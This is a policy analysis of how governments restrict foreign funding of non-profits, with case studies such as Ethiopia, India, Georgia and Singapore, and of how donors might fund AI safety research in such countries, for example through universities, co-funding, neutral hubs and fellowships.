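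Chaudhry studied all but the smallest countries from 1990 to 2013 and confirmed that elections matter. She rated competition for parliament on a seven-point scale, and each step up raised the odds of a foreign-funding law by about 30 per cent. But at any given level of competition, countries that were more democratic overall had fewer such laws. The laws therefore seem most likely where a ruling party could lose an election but faces few other limits on its power, a description that fits Orbán's Hungary fairly well.

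Her result on aid is the opposite of theirs. Countries that depended more on aid were less likely to restrict foreign funding, apparently because they feared losing it. In 2016, when the Kyrgyz parliament voted down a bill modelled on Russia's foreign agent law, one opponent explained, "We need this money." But parliament passed a similar bill in 2024.

The two results may be compatible because Dupuy and colleagues used the amount of aid, whereas Chaudhry used aid as a share of the economy. India receives a lot of aid, but the total is tiny relative to its GDP, so officials may notice foreign money everywhere and still be able to do without it. Nepal pays for about 40 per cent of state spending with aid and has more reason to be careful. Russia followed the same pattern over time, as some in government defended Soros's grants while the country needed them.

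### When governments choose laws over violence

Chaudhry also asked why some governments pass laws against non-profits while others beat or jail their staff. She argues that the choice depends on how urgent the threat is. Police can break up a protest the same day, but violence draws condemnation abroad and can bring more people onto the streets. A law takes months to pass and looks like ordinary regulation, so it suits a slower threat, such as a group that might help the opposition at the next election.

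Her data partly support this. She counted attacks by state agents on activists in Amnesty International's reports and found about 4 per cent more attacks for each additional protest in the previous year. Closer elections had no clear effect on violence. Her theory also predicts fewer new restrictions when protests rise. The estimate for funding laws is in that direction, but it is too imprecise to rule out chance.

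She adds a case study of India, based on interviews, that links the stricter law of 2010 to the electoral threat from the Aam Aadmi Party, which grew out of a non-profit. Activists founded the party only in 2012, so it could help explain how officials later used the law, but not why parliament passed it.

Georgia doesn't fit the theory well either. In 2024 and 2025 police beat protesters while parliament was passing laws against foreign-funded groups, so the government evidently didn't have to choose between the two.

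### Copying the neighbours

Neighbouring countries often pass similar laws within a few years of one another. Glasius and colleagues tested whether this was because governments were frightened by protests nearby or because they were copying each other's laws. They found almost no sign that protests in the region, or even at home, led to new restrictions. Neighbours' laws mattered much more. If the average number of restrictions in the rest of a region rose by one, the expected number in a given country doubled. When they defined neighbours by distance instead of by region, the expected number rose by half.

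Similar neighbours could also adopt the same solution independently, and a statistical association can't rule that out. The researchers therefore compared the wording of 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa, and found that 20 contained provisions closely resembling those in another country's earlier law. Eritrea, Ethiopia and Sudan, for instance, all adopted a restriction that had first appeared in Egypt. Governments rarely write nearly identical sentences by accident, so this is the best evidence of cause in any of these studies.

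Bromley, Schofer and Longhofer think governments also copy restrictions from countries outside their region. They find that countries linked to illiberal or anti-Western international organisations were more likely to restrict foreign funding, and that restrictions spread faster as more countries adopted them. They interpret this as a reaction against the Western-led order that had promoted non-profits since the Cold War. However, a government already hostile to Western donors might both join such organisations and restrict foreign funding, so membership may not have caused the restrictions.

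Georgia's translation of FARA shows that governments also borrow laws from liberal democracies. But Georgian groups don't have the protection of American courts.

### Whether foreign money is the trigger or the pretext

If foreign money itself triggered crackdowns, countries that received more of it should be more likely to pass restrictive laws, and there is some evidence that they are. Besides the link with total aid, figures in *National Sovereignty and Transnational Philanthropy* (Oelberger and Shachter, 2020) show that countries that later passed restrictive laws had received an average of about $467,000 a year in American foundation grants to local non-profits, compared with $44,000 over a similar period for countries that passed none. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first group includes China and India, and a single country received $36 million in one year.

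Other results make foreign money look more like a pretext. Glasius and colleagues found that faster growth in the number of non-profits was associated with slightly fewer restrictions, the opposite of what we would expect if governments were reacting to a surge in foreign-funded groups. Chaudhry notes that a government can gain politically from calling a group a foreign agent even when the group is no threat. And Georgia passed its harshest laws in 2025, just after the Trump administration had cut off most American aid worldwide. The cuts should have reassured a government that feared foreign money, although they also removed a reason for restraint.

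The election results fit both explanations, because a worried ruling party may both fear that foreign money will help its rivals and see that the accusation will win votes. Most likely, political competition and neighbours' examples determine when a government acts, while foreign money makes some groups easier to attack. Nobody has yet tested the trigger explanation properly, which would require yearly figures on the foreign money reaching non-profits in each country, separate from aid to governments.

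### Ethiopia's 2009 law

Ethiopia held an unusually competitive election in 2005. The opposition made large gains and disputed the result, and security forces killed nearly 200 people in the protests that followed. In 2009 the government passed the Charities and Societies Proclamation, one of the most restrictive laws of its kind.

Under the Ethiopian law, a group that received more than 10 per cent of its money from abroad could no longer work on human rights, democracy, equality between ethnic groups or the sexes, the rights of children and disabled people, conflict resolution, or the justice system. It could still run clinics, schools and farm projects. Few Ethiopians could afford to donate to a rights group, so the limit amounted to a ban for most such groups. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* notes that the law also capped administrative costs at 30 per cent of a group's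 budget.

Of the 125 local groups working on human rights and democracy in Ethiopia, only 12 or 13 managed to re-register for that work, according to Right and colleagues. The authorities froze the bank accounts of two of the best known, the Ethiopian Human Rights Council and the Ethiopian Women Lawyers Association. Both survived but dismissed most of their staff, and the lawyers' association had to stop most of its free legal help for women.

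*Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015), the main study of what happened to the rest, found that most local human rights groups disappeared. So did most "briefcase" organisations, which existed mainly to collect grants, so the government could claim some success in removing fakes. The survivors had either moved to permitted work or given their old work a new name. A group that had promoted children's rights, for example, might describe itself as improving child welfare.

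Foreign donors fared better than the groups they had supported. The Ethiopian government let them negotiate exemptions for their own programmes, and the European Union secured an agreement that let its money bypass the limit. Right and colleagues found that only two of the five donor governments most committed to democracy in Ethiopia reduced their democracy aid. The other three sent it through international organisations and cut off local groups that still worked in the forbidden areas, so a donor looking only at its own spending could have concluded that the law had changed little.

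An AI safety laboratory that tested models for deception could probably have kept its foreign grants under this law, because such testing was not on the forbidden list. A study of how police used AI would have touched on rights and the justice system, which were on the list. The cap on administrative costs might have been a problem for both, because officials counted some spending on training and travel as administrative.

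In February 2019 Ethiopia's parliament replaced the law with one that dropped the 10 per cent limit on foreign funding. Abiy Ahmed had become prime minister the year before, after years of mass protests, so the repeal owed more to domestic politics than to foreign pressure. Rights groups could take foreign money again, but those that had closed a decade earlier had lost their staff and local contacts. Officials kept the power to close groups under the new law, and in late 2024 the authorities suspended several rights organisations, including the Human Rights Council.

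### Whether donors leave

Early studies found that governments gave a country less aid after it restricted non-profits. According to the *ARNOVA 2025 proposal*, a plan for further research on donors, Dupuy and Prakash's *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?* (2018) found that between 1993 and 2012 such a law was associated with a 32 per cent drop in aid from individual governments, but no change in aid from bodies such as the World Bank.

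Right and colleagues studied which kinds of aid fell after recipient countries passed restrictive laws. They sorted more than two million projects from 19 donor countries by purpose and compared each donor's spending in each recipient country before and after the law. The donors most committed to democracy cut their democracy aid by about 70 per cent, or $3.3 million a year for the average donor-recipient pair. The cut grew from 57 per cent in the first year to 84 per cent by the fifth. It fell mainly on non-profits, and funding for democracy projects run through the recipient's government did not fall. Aid for services and infrastructure showed no consistent change.

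One of the study's two ways of identifying committed donors could have produced part of this result by chance. It selects pairs in which democracy aid was a large share of the total just before the law, and unusually high shares tend to fall afterward anyway. But the other method, which uses the donor's spending worldwide, gives nearly the same estimate, so this problem can't explain most of the drop. Few donors left completely, with only 31 of 271 such pairs falling to zero for the full five years after a law.

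A government that passes such a law can therefore expect donors to give less to its critics but about as much as before for roads and clinics. Chaudhry and Heiss (2025), in *Are Donors Really Responding?*, similarly find that donors move money within restrictive countries from sensitive issues to causes the government accepts. Threats of larger cuts don't always deter governments either. The United States paused more than $95 million in aid to Georgia's government in 2024, but the government passed harsher laws the next year.

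Private foundations are a closer parallel to AI safety donors, and they seem to behave differently. Oelberger and Shachter examined American foundations' grants of more than $10,000 to local non-profits abroad between 2000 and 2012. They compared the change in giving to 21 countries that passed restrictive laws with the change over the same years in giving to countries that did not. This method removes initial differences between the two groups, but it works only if giving to both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

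Research on laws restricting foreign funding found that the number of foundation grants to local non-profits rose by nearly a fifth relative to countries without such laws, and the share going to human rights hardly changed. The exception was in low-income countries, where foundations gave less through intermediaries based abroad, although some of those results were fragile. Foundations may be less cautious than governments because they have no embassies or trade talks to protect.

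The estimate for total money is too uncertain to be reassuring, since it is compatible with anything from a fall of about half to a fivefold rise. There were also few grants, averaging about one per country each year before the laws. The data end in 2012, before Russia's foreign agent law had much effect and well before China's 2017 law or India's ban on passing foreign money between groups. Oelberger and Shachter also had to treat every law as equally strict, so they counted Ethiopia's restrictions the same as Canada's.

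### Whether the public trusts foreign-funded groups

Politicians who attack foreign-funded groups usually assume that voters will approve. In Good Authority, Dupuy, Ron and Prakash argue that this assumption is often safe because such groups have few local donors to defend them. They suggest that the American Civil Liberties Union's many American donors would probably mobilise if a president attacked it, but that far fewer people would do so if its money came from Norway.

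This is an argument rather than a survey result, and the paper acknowledges that researchers know little about what makes people support local non-profits. Chaudhry likewise cautions that research on how leaders gain from attacking unpopular donors relies on limited polling. Testing the claim would require describing the same group to similar people in several countries, changing only the source of its money. A poll showing low trust in foreign-funded groups isn't enough, because people may dislike the groups' causes or have heard years of hostile government publicity.

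The three researchers also wrote that people rarely protest on behalf of foreign-funded groups. Since then, tens of thousands have done so in Georgia and Hungary, though many were probably defending elections or their country's place in Europe more than any particular organisation. The protests delayed Georgia's law by a year and helped stop Hungary's 2025 bill. A small AI safety institute probably could not attract such crowds if a law affected it alone.

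### Science and the work that never starts

Most of these researchers studied human rights, democracy or foreign aid as a whole. None examined AI safety, and scientific research hardly appears in their data. The laws often don't cover universities, which do much of the technical work on AI safety, and counts of non-profits often leave them out too. The closest evidence comes from Oelberger and Shachter, who in a secondary check looked at the share of foundation grants going to subjects other than human rights and again found no clear effect of the laws.

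The Ethiopian law and the shift in donors' money both suggest that governments mainly want to stop political work, so a technical laboratory may be at less risk of a crackdown than an advocacy group. But an AI laboratory may hold military or industrial secrets, which could put it at greater risk than this evidence suggests.

The data also leave out people who avoided a subject because they feared the state. Alexander Tarnavsky, who sponsored Russia's law on undesirable organisations, described it as a weapon on the wall that "never fires". If the threat alone deters people, there is no closure or prosecution to count. If a foundation replaces a grant on AI regulation with an equal one on medical software, its total giving stays the same. These studies therefore probably underestimate the harm to sensitive work, and the error should be largest where people are most afraid.

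## Funding and partnership models compared

A donor who wants to support AI safety in a particular country has to choose whom to pay and through whom. The table compares eight models, and its last column rates the evidence on how well each one holds up under a suspicious government. Most of that evidence comes from fields other than AI.

| Model | Legal exposure | Who can stop it | Cost in independence | Case evidence | Strength of evidence |
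|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grants to advocacy groups | High where a law covers "political activity" | Home or justice ministry, prosecutors | Low, since the group sets its own agenda | Greenpeace India lost its permit, and most of Ethiopia's rights groups closed | Strong |
| Grants to universities | Often low, because many laws exempt state universities | Education ministry, university managers | Moderate | Russia's parliament thanked Soros for his science grants, but Hungary forced out his university | Moderate |
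| Regranting | High where the law bans or traces onward transfers | Whoever licenses the intermediary | Depends on the intermediary | India banned transfers, and Hungarian police raided the operator of Norway's fund | Moderate |
| Public co-funding | Low in the host country | The host government | High, since officials help choose the work | The Gates Foundation's research competitions in India outlasted actions against other foreign-funded groups | Moderate |
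| Neutral hubs | Low in the hub, unchanged in the researchers' own countries | The hub's government, or either rival through travel rules | Moderate | Chinese and American scientists met in Singapore in 2025 and 2026 | Weak |
| Fellowships and computing used abroad | Low for the donor, but fellows may face questions at home | Visa officers, employers, export-control officials | Low | China and the United States both limit Chinese researchers' travel | Weak |
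| Contracts with social enterprises | Moderate, since officials may see a disguised grant | Police, tax and company regulators | Moderate, since the customer sets the task | Concordia AI works openly in Beijing | Weak |
| Domestic donors | Low on paper | The state, often through the donor's business | High where donors need official favour | Indian donations kept Greenpeace India alive, but Dynasty's Russian donor could not protect it | Mixed |

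### Advocates, universities and intermediaries

Direct grants to advocacy groups have the worst record, in several countries with quite different laws. That record probably overstates the danger somewhat, because court judgments and newspapers seldom mention a group that takes foreign money for twenty years without trouble. Advocacy grants also support groups that can openly tell a government it is wrong, which the safer models mostly don't. In a country with dependable courts, this benefit may be worth the risk.

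A state university is a safer partner partly because the government already controls much of what it does. Officials who dislike a project can call the vice-chancellor instead of cracking down publicly. Donors may not notice when a project is quietly cancelled this way, so the good record of university grants probably makes them look slightly safer than they are. Central European University differed because its donor had founded it. A grant to an existing department at a public university would draw less attention than a new institute with a foreign billionaire's name attached.

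Regranting lets someone who knows the local researchers choose among them, which a programme officer in San Francisco can't do well. But it also gives officials a single organisation to attack. When the Hungarian government targeted Ökotárs, auditors inspected dozens of the groups Ökotárs had funded. Regranting also doesn't change where the money came from. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions a small budget for regranting to outside researchers, with Coefficient as Resolution's only funder at first. An Indian institute that took one of those grants would have to name Coefficient in its annual return.

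### Britain's Alignment Project

The largest example of public co-funding in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) launched in July 2025. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control.

The Alignment Project began with £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists partners including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British public research funders, Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Partners can contribute computing time or venture capital as well as grants, so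 the total may not all be cash.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 short expressions of interest from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team strength, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with a "research sponsor" assigned by the institute, before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. Sixty projects in eight countries won grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. One Stanford team is working on training methods with more predictable results, and economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems.

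The UK government's Alignment Project funds universities only if they are eligible for research funding from their own country's public funder, and non-profits only if they are registered at home. Most recipients are therefore organisations that their own governments already recognise, which gives the project some political protection, perhaps by accident. The same rules exclude the independent researchers and informal groups that often start a new field.

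The project is weak evidence that co-funding calms suspicious governments, because Britain was never likely to crack down on these donors. British co-funding may not help recipients elsewhere at all. An Indian official would still see a grant from London as foreign money, some of it from a foreign state. In Washington, Senator Cruz treated the Centre for the Governance of AI's work with the same British institute as grounds for suspicion. A donor who wants this kind of protection in India needs an Indian ministry as a partner, as the Gates Foundation had.

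A public partner can also change its plans. In February 2026 the institute promised a second round for that summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Lack of money doesn't seem to be the reason, since the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the project began, now runs Resolution, whose single grant from Coefficient is more than four times the whole £27 million. It is unclear whether his move was connected to the missing round. But a private donor that pays this much can easily draw expert staff away from a government programme it might want as a partner.

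### Singapore as a neutral hub

A neutral hub is an organisation placed in a third country so that researchers from rival states can meet or receive funding there. Singapore is the best-developed example in AI safety, and its government wants the role. In Teo (2026), *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, the digital development minister said Singapore could not outspend the biggest spenders on AI and would compete on trust instead. She described safety as part of what the country offers businesses.

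Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries, held the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in spring 2025, which led to a research agenda called the Singapore Consensus. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* describes the second meeting, held in May 2026, as a chance to update the agenda after a year of more capable models and more misuse.

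The result was Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It groups the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. The contributors added the last area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also want more work on models that anyone can download, and on tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

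The contributors are politically more unusual than the agenda. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as CAICT and an official of India's IT ministry. Bengio and colleagues made agreement easier by calling the text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". They also argued that companies and countries can share safety research without losing much competitive advantage. That argument is weakest for research on cyberattacks, where a better test of dangerous abilities can also show an attacker what to aim for.

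It is less clear who will pay for the research. Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the projects the Consensus prioritized, but she named no donor or sum.

Other organisations have set up alongside the government's effort. FAR.AI chose Singapore for its first office abroad, according to *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*. The Singapore AI Safety Hub runs a shared workspace and events. American and Chinese AI companies are also opening offices there, as Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*.

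Singapore will find it harder to stay neutral as China and the United States build rival organisations. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). China invited Singapore to take part, and in September the Singaporean government said it would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and others (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). Some American politicians would see joining as moving closer to China. Refusing might do little harm to relations with China, since its internet regulator held talks with IMDA in Beijing in November and reported that both sides had agreed to deepen their cooperation.

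Any donor using the hub would also face Singapore's own law against foreign interference. Passed in 2021, it lets officials designate people and groups as "politically significant" and make them report foreign donations. In 2017, Singapore expelled a prominent professor whom it accused of trying to influence its foreign policy on behalf of another country. A foreign-funded group there can probably discuss American and Chinese AI safely, but campaigning on Singapore's own AI laws would be riskier.

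A Singaporean non-profit is still foreign under China's 2017 law. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, helped IMDA and Concordia AI run the secretariat for the Consensus. Critics could cite its role in the secretariat to attack the agenda as foreign advocacy.

Donors can undermine a hub's neutrality by how they describe their aims. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, including by helping those two coordinate. It also argues that AI is more likely to go well if more democratic countries shape it. A Chinese official could easily see a hub funded on those terms as part of the other side.

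### The AI Governance Exchange

One small project shows that starting a hub takes little money, but that staying neutral on such a budget is hard. In *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, Yuanyuan Sun, a former machine learning engineer, and Jeffery Wang, who had done policy research at ByteDance, asked for $20,000 to set up a non-profit in Singapore that would connect Western and Chinese people working on AI safety. They raised $12,365.

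About $5,000 was to pay for incorporation, including $1,500 for a local director. The rest would cover travel and a month of work in Singapore around a machine learning conference in April 2025. They chose the date because many Chinese and American researchers who can't visit each other's countries could attend the conference.

Sun and Wang turned down fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an existing charity receives donations for a project that has no legal status yet. They said it would have made the Exchange an American entity. But they raised the money on Manifund, an American platform, so a suspicious official could still have traced it to the United States.

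They also planned to explain foreign safety rules to Chinese AI laboratories and to help others demonstrate AI dangers in ways that would persuade Chinese policymakers. They wrote that working from Singapore let them do things that Chinese organisations could not do because of "sensitivity concerns", and that their contacts would eventually help shape Chinese policy. Groups like this write for donors and officials at the same time. Western donors would find these claims attractive, but Chinese police could read them as an admission of foreign political work. In an earlier version on Manifund, they also wrote that the government tightly controls non-profits in China, but they left this out of the later one.

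It is unclear whether the Exchange ever incorporated, so it tells us about the model's difficulties but nothing about its results.

### Fellowships, computing credits and contracts

Fellowships and computing credits avoid most foreign-funding laws because the money never enters the researcher's country. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* (2026) offers grants, offices and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to people who will work there in person. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on openly released models. A researcher could in principle use these credits from home.

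Credits and fellowships both have gaps. Several American AI companies don't offer their models in mainland China, so credits are least available where travel is also hardest. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) warns that application windows are short. Fellowships also take people out of the local field, at least for a while, whereas Soros's $500 grants kept scientists working in Russia. The local field would lose less if a fellowship also paid for a year at home afterwards, though that year's money would again be foreign.

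Contracts with companies or social enterprises can avoid laws written for donations, such as India's. Under FARA, however, a contract can be riskier than a grant, because a customer that orders policy work is plainly requesting it. A donor therefore can't use one standard agreement everywhere. A contract also lets the customer choose the research question and sometimes keep the findings private.

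A group with domestic donors avoids being legally classed as foreign-funded in most countries, and it has people at home who might defend it. But a rich local donor usually has a business that the state can hurt. Many small donations are safer, but technical AI safety research doesn't have the kind of public following that kept Greenpeace India going.

### When a grant is worth the added risk

A simple calculation can help a donor compare two models. The numbers are invented. Suppose a country's AI safety field produces 100 units of work a year, where one unit is a solid research paper or its equivalent. A direct grant to an advocacy group would yield 10 units a year for five years, or 50 in total. A crackdown would cut the whole field's output by 40 per cent for five years, a loss of 200 units.

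The direct grant breaks even if it raises the chance of a crackdown by 25 percentage points, because 0.25 × 200 = 50.

A university partnership over the same period would yield only 30 units but add just 3 percentage points of risk. Its expected loss is 3 per cent of 200, or 6 units, which leaves a net gain of 24. The direct grant does worse than the partnership if it adds more than 13 percentage points of risk.

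| Risk added by the direct grant | Expected loss | Net result | Compared with the partnership's 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 40 | Better |
| 13 points | 26 | 24 | Equal |
| 20 points | 40 | 10 | Worse |
| 25 points | 50 | 0 | Worse |
| 40 points | 80 | −30 | Worse |

Only the risk added by a grant counts against it, because the donor isn't responsible for a crackdown that would have happened anyway. If the field would lose 200 units in a crackdown, and the grant raises the chance of one from 30 to 35 per cent, the expected loss rises from 60 units to 70, and the grant is responsible for only the extra 10. Giving in a dangerous country can therefore be reasonable if the grant barely changes the danger, while giving in a calm country can be a bad choice if the grant would be the first thing to draw officials' attention.

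The existing risk does matter in another way, because a crackdown would probably end the grantee's own work too. The calculation ignores this, so its 50 units are too optimistic wherever a crackdown is likely. The assumed loss may also be too low. In Ethiopia, only about a tenth of the local human rights groups managed to re-register for that work. If the cut were 90 per cent instead of 40, the loss would be 450 units, and the direct grant would break even at only 11 points.

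The sum also gives a strange answer for very small fields, because it includes only work that already exists. If a country's researchers produced only 20 units a year, a crackdown would eliminate 40 units, and the direct grant would score higher even if it made a crackdown certain. In a country where AI safety is just starting, most of the loss would be research that people never take up because the subject has become dangerous.

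Some harms can't be quantified. If a researcher is imprisoned, for example, counting the papers they would have written leaves out the harm to them. Advocacy and research may not be comparable either, since a good law could matter more than fifty papers, but a clumsy campaign could delay legislation for years.

The added risk is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has measured the effect of a single grant. A programme officer who thinks a grant adds 10 points can't be sure it doesn't add 20, and in this example that difference would change the choice. The calculation is still useful because it shows what a donor has to believe to prefer the direct grant, which here is that it adds less than 13 points. People who know the country can debate that claim.

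### Naming donors or keeping quiet

Funders have practical reasons to be discreet. Cyrus Eaton's publicity hurt the Pugwash scientists, whereas the foundations that funded the seismic stations in Kazakhstan stayed in the background and caused little trouble. A hostile ministry can also use a published list of grants to identify people to target.

Donors can choose how much to tell the public about a grant, but a group that conceals a foreign donor from Indian or Chinese officials can turn a lawful grant into an offence.

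Hiding a donor's name protects people until someone finds out, and then it does more harm than openness would have. In 1966 and 1967, American newspapers and magazines revealed that the CIA had secretly supported the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist intellectuals, partly through foundations. The poet Stephen Spender, who had helped edit its magazine *Encounter*, said he had not known and resigned. Writers who had taken the money in good faith had to explain themselves for years. Once a newspaper reveals that a group hid a private foundation's support, the group will find it hard to explain how that differs from secret CIA funding.

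The risk of exposure grows over time. If the chance is 10 per cent a year (another invented number), it reaches about 41 per cent over a five-year grant. Discretion therefore suits a single meeting better than an institute that needs funding for years.

Sun wrote that major AI governance organisations could vouch for the AI Governance Exchange, but preferred to name them only to people interested in funding it. The organisations may have had good reasons to stay unnamed, such as protecting staff who travel to China. But without the names, a small donor could not judge the endorsement, and a hostile official could imagine worse backers than the real ones.

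A reasonable compromise is to publish each grant's donor, amount and purpose, but leave out the names of junior staff and individual fellows. Recipients should always know where the money comes from. If a grant would be too dangerous to publish even in that form, the donor should probably not make it.

### State approval and capture

Partnership with a government lowers the risk of a crackdown by giving officials a say in the work. It also risks capture, in which the research gradually comes to serve the partner more than the public. Donors to the Alignment Project have to watch for capture by AI companies as well as by the state, because both fund it.

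OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's money, and the company will benefit if the research makes its products easier to control and trust. That isn't improper, since everyone else will benefit too. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) discusses the pledges alongside wider worries about digital sovereignty, or how far a country depends on foreign technology companies. The advisory board is another possible weak point because Yoshua Bengio sits on it and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals, so nothing suggests that he influenced the award, but a published rule on conflicts of interest would make that easier to check.

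State capture of the Alignment Project would mostly show in the research it never funds. It funds research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try, and on how to design systems that don't try. Neither topic covers the British government's own use of AI. A programme can legitimately have a narrow purpose, but if every private donor moved its money into such programmes, hardly anyone would be left to fund research on how governments use AI. The problem is worse in China, where supervisory units can veto projects.

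People who favour state approval reply that without it, there would often be no research in such countries at all. They are probably right about technical work, because a method for detecting deception in a model is just as useful if a ministry approved it. But approval takes away much of the value of research on what governments should do. A donor can limit the damage by insisting on a written right to publish unwelcome results and by keeping some of its budget outside the partnership.

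### Who should decide

The programme officer who approves a grant usually runs much less legal risk than the people who receive it. The officer risks an embarrassing failure at worst, while recipients in India and China risk prison or detention, and Ecodefense's director had to leave Russia.

This is a strong argument for giving local staff a veto over whether to take the money, how to describe it and when to stop. They also tend to know more than the donor about local risks, such as which official is hostile this year. But their agreement means less if they need the grant to pay their rent. A donor can make refusal easier by paying for independent legal advice before anyone signs, and by promising some money for closing down safely.

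Staff need a say in ending funding as well as starting it. Dmitry Zimin's decision to close the Dynasty Foundation and MacArthur's early departure from Russia were defensible, but they ended other people's grants.

Even a staff veto is not enough, because backlash also falls on researchers outside the organisation, which cannot consent on their behalf. A donor could privately ask a few local researchers who would get none of the money whether they object to the grant. Some may object because they want the grant themselves or dislike the recipient. An objection deserves more weight when it rests on something specific, such as a recent police visit or a dean who has started asking about foreign partners.
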